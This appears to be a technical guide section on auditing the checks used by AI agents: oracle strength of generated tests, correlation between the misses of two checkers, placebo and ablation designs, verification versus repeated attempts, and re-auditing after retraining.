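Shi and colleagues designed a score, Oracle Strength, that gives no credit for accidental crashes. Their program changes the result that an assertion should examine. It reverses a true-or-false result, adds 1 to a whole number, adds characters to text, or changes the type of error that a function raises. Each mutant counts as 1 if the test's assertions detect the change, and as 0 if the test passes or fails for another reason. Oracle Strength is the average over the results that the tests reach.

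For example, the program changes `return 29` to `return 29 + 1`. A test that calls the function for 2024 scores 0 if it asserts nothing or only requires a positive number, and scores 1 if it requires 29.

Shi and colleagues applied the score to tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions.

| What the program changed | Oracle Strength |
|---|---|
| Returned values, overall | 0.842 |
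| True-or-false values | 0.899 |
| Collections, such as lists | 0.710 |
| The type of error raised | 0.625 |
| The contents of certain objects | 0.325 |

These tests usually checked simple results closely, but often checked only that an object existed, not what it contained. The figure for object contents comes from only 163 cases.

Oracle Strength leaves out results that the tests never reach, so a high score doesn't mean that the tests are thorough. In a separate measurement, Shi and colleagues deleted error-handling code, and the tests detected the deletion in only 10% of cases.

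Both scores are also based on the assumption that the code's current behavior is correct, so a test that requires faulty behavior can get a perfect score. To find such a test, the auditor needs an expected result that does not come from the code.

### Measuring what two checkers miss together

An auditor who wants to know whether a second checker is worth adding should run both on the same faulty items and count the joint misses. Suppose checker A misses 60 of 200 faults and checker B misses 80. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.30 × 0.40 × 200, or 24. Suppose they actually both miss 44. With *m*ᴀ and *m*ʙ for the shares that each misses and *m*ᴀʙ for the share that both miss, the correlation between their misses is

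*ρ* = (*m*ᴀʙ − *m*ᴀ·*m*ʙ) / √[*m*ᴀ(1 − *m*ᴀ)·*m*ʙ(1 − *m*ʙ)] = (0.22 − 0.12) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.45

B catches 60% of all the faults but only 16 of the 60 that A missed, or 27%. A developer who already uses A should judge B by the 27% and count the false alarms that B would add.

Showing that B helps because it is different, and not just because it is better, also requires comparing a mixed pair of reviews with two reviews by B. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using the same 150 seeded errors as the earlier study of fresh contexts. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors.

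Reading the items that every judge gets wrong can show whether the judges share a tendency. In Kohli's experiment, about half of the errors on the items that all nine judges got wrong came from seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. A new judge with the same tendency would add little.

### Removing the check or replacing it

A check that catches deliberately planted errors may still not improve an agent's results if the agent rarely makes such errors or would have corrected them anyway. To find out, the auditor has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the check.

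Comparing runs where the agent chose to check with runs where it didn't isn't enough to show whether a check works, because hard tasks and careful work can both lead to more checks. The experiment in which coding agents were told to write more or fewer tests avoided this problem by changing the instructions and keeping the models the same.

The result also depends on how the auditor removes a step. *ReflCtrl* (2025) suppressed reflection by changing a model's internal activations. Making this change only at the start of each reasoning step cut tokens by up to 43.2% while preserving accuracy, but making it at every token did more harm. An auditor who used only the second method might have blamed the missing reflection for damage the method caused.

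Removing a check also removes computation and a chance to revise the work. A placebo replaces the check with a different task that keeps both. For example, instead of reviewing its patch, the agent could write an equally long description of it for the project's records, then have the same chance to edit the patch. If the results are as good as with the review, looking for errors added nothing. This comparison may understate the review's value, because an agent can notice a mistake while describing its work.

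Mahmud ran a related experiment with three models as reviewers, varying whether they gave the verdict before or after their reasons and whether they had to trace the design step by step. Asking for the trace after the verdict tripled the output length but lowered accuracy by 1 point on average. Asking for a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points, and asking for the trace before the verdict raised it by 11 to 16 points, depending on the model.

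The tracing therefore helped only when it could influence the verdict. But writing before the verdict also gives the model extra computation for reaching it, so the benefit may not come from the checking itself. A full placebo test would replace the tracing before the verdict with equally long text that checks nothing.

### Spending the same computation on another attempt

Even if a check beats a placebo, another attempt at the task might be a better use of the computation. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that, on tasks with objective answers, a model's revision behaves like a fresh attempt when the model has no new information. Calling such a revision a check may therefore add nothing to trying again.

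A fair comparison between checking an answer and making more attempts depends on which tokens the auditor counts. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628, while one attempt at solving the problem involved writing 5,284 tokens and reading 795. The verifier therefore used about as many tokens as eight attempts if the auditor counts only writing, or 19 if the auditor also counts reading.

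With the lower count, the alternative was to accept an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. Of the 35 answers accepted this way, 29 were right (83%). Over three runs, the verifier approved 105 answers, and 92 of them were right (88%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Having a model attempt a problem several times has often worked better than having it review its own answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found that repeated attempts beat two well-known self-review methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, when given the same number of tokens. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), self-checking made results worse on every benchmark. Taking a majority vote among four attempts raised accuracy over a single attempt by 3.4 points on grade-school problems and 4.8 points on the harder MATH-500.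 As the title indicates, verification did better than voting when a stronger model did the verifying.

More attempts don't always improve accuracy. When Mahmud's reviewers judged each design five times and took the majority verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because the reviewers kept making the same errors. With coding agents, a simple vote may miss a correct patch because two correct patches can look quite different. An auditor who gives the agent a second attempt also needs to give it a way to choose between the patches, such as the project's existing tests, and count the resources used to choose.

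### Following a failed check

The auditor should also record what the agent does after each flag. In 1,000 ordinary tasks, the audited check would flag 30 of the 200 wrong results and 80 of the 800 right ones. If the agent repaired half of the flagged errors and spoiled a quarter of the flagged correct results, it would gain 15 correct results and lose 20, so using the check would leave it with five fewer.

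A more direct experiment is to change the check's verdict. The auditor stops a run just after the check and continues it twice from the same point, once with a message that the check passed and once with a message that it failed. If the agent submits the same work in both cases, the verdict has no influence. Because agents vary from run to run, the auditor needs several continuations with each message to separate its effect from chance. The True-Thinking Score uses a similar idea within a model's reasoning.

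If the agent's patch is sound and the failure message is false, however, a good agent investigates and leaves the patch unchanged. The final results therefore matter more than whether the agent reacted.

Sometimes a model's finding comes too late to affect its verdict. In 15 of the responses that Mahmud collected, a model gave its verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its reasoning. Gemma 4 declared one design correct, then wrote: "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." When the models had to give their reasons first, they got the verdict right in all 15 cases.

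### Repeating the audit

Retraining can change both the errors a model makes and its ability to notice them. For example, fine-tuning shrank the blind spot of one of Tsui's models so much that the earlier measurement was no longer accurate. Models hosted by a company can also change even if the user hasn't retrained them.

The auditor should keep some of the original items to compare the new model with the old one. These items must stay out of the training data, or the model could learn those particular faults and appear to have a better check. The auditor should also collect natural errors from the new model, because the old ones may no longer resemble the mistakes it makes.

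Even if a check stays the same, the chance that work it passes is wrong depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If the agent improves until only 5% of its work is wrong, a pass from the good check lowers the chance of error to about 1.1%, while a pass from the audited check lowers it only to 4.7%. Users may see far fewer errors in work that passes the audited check, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the agent's better work.
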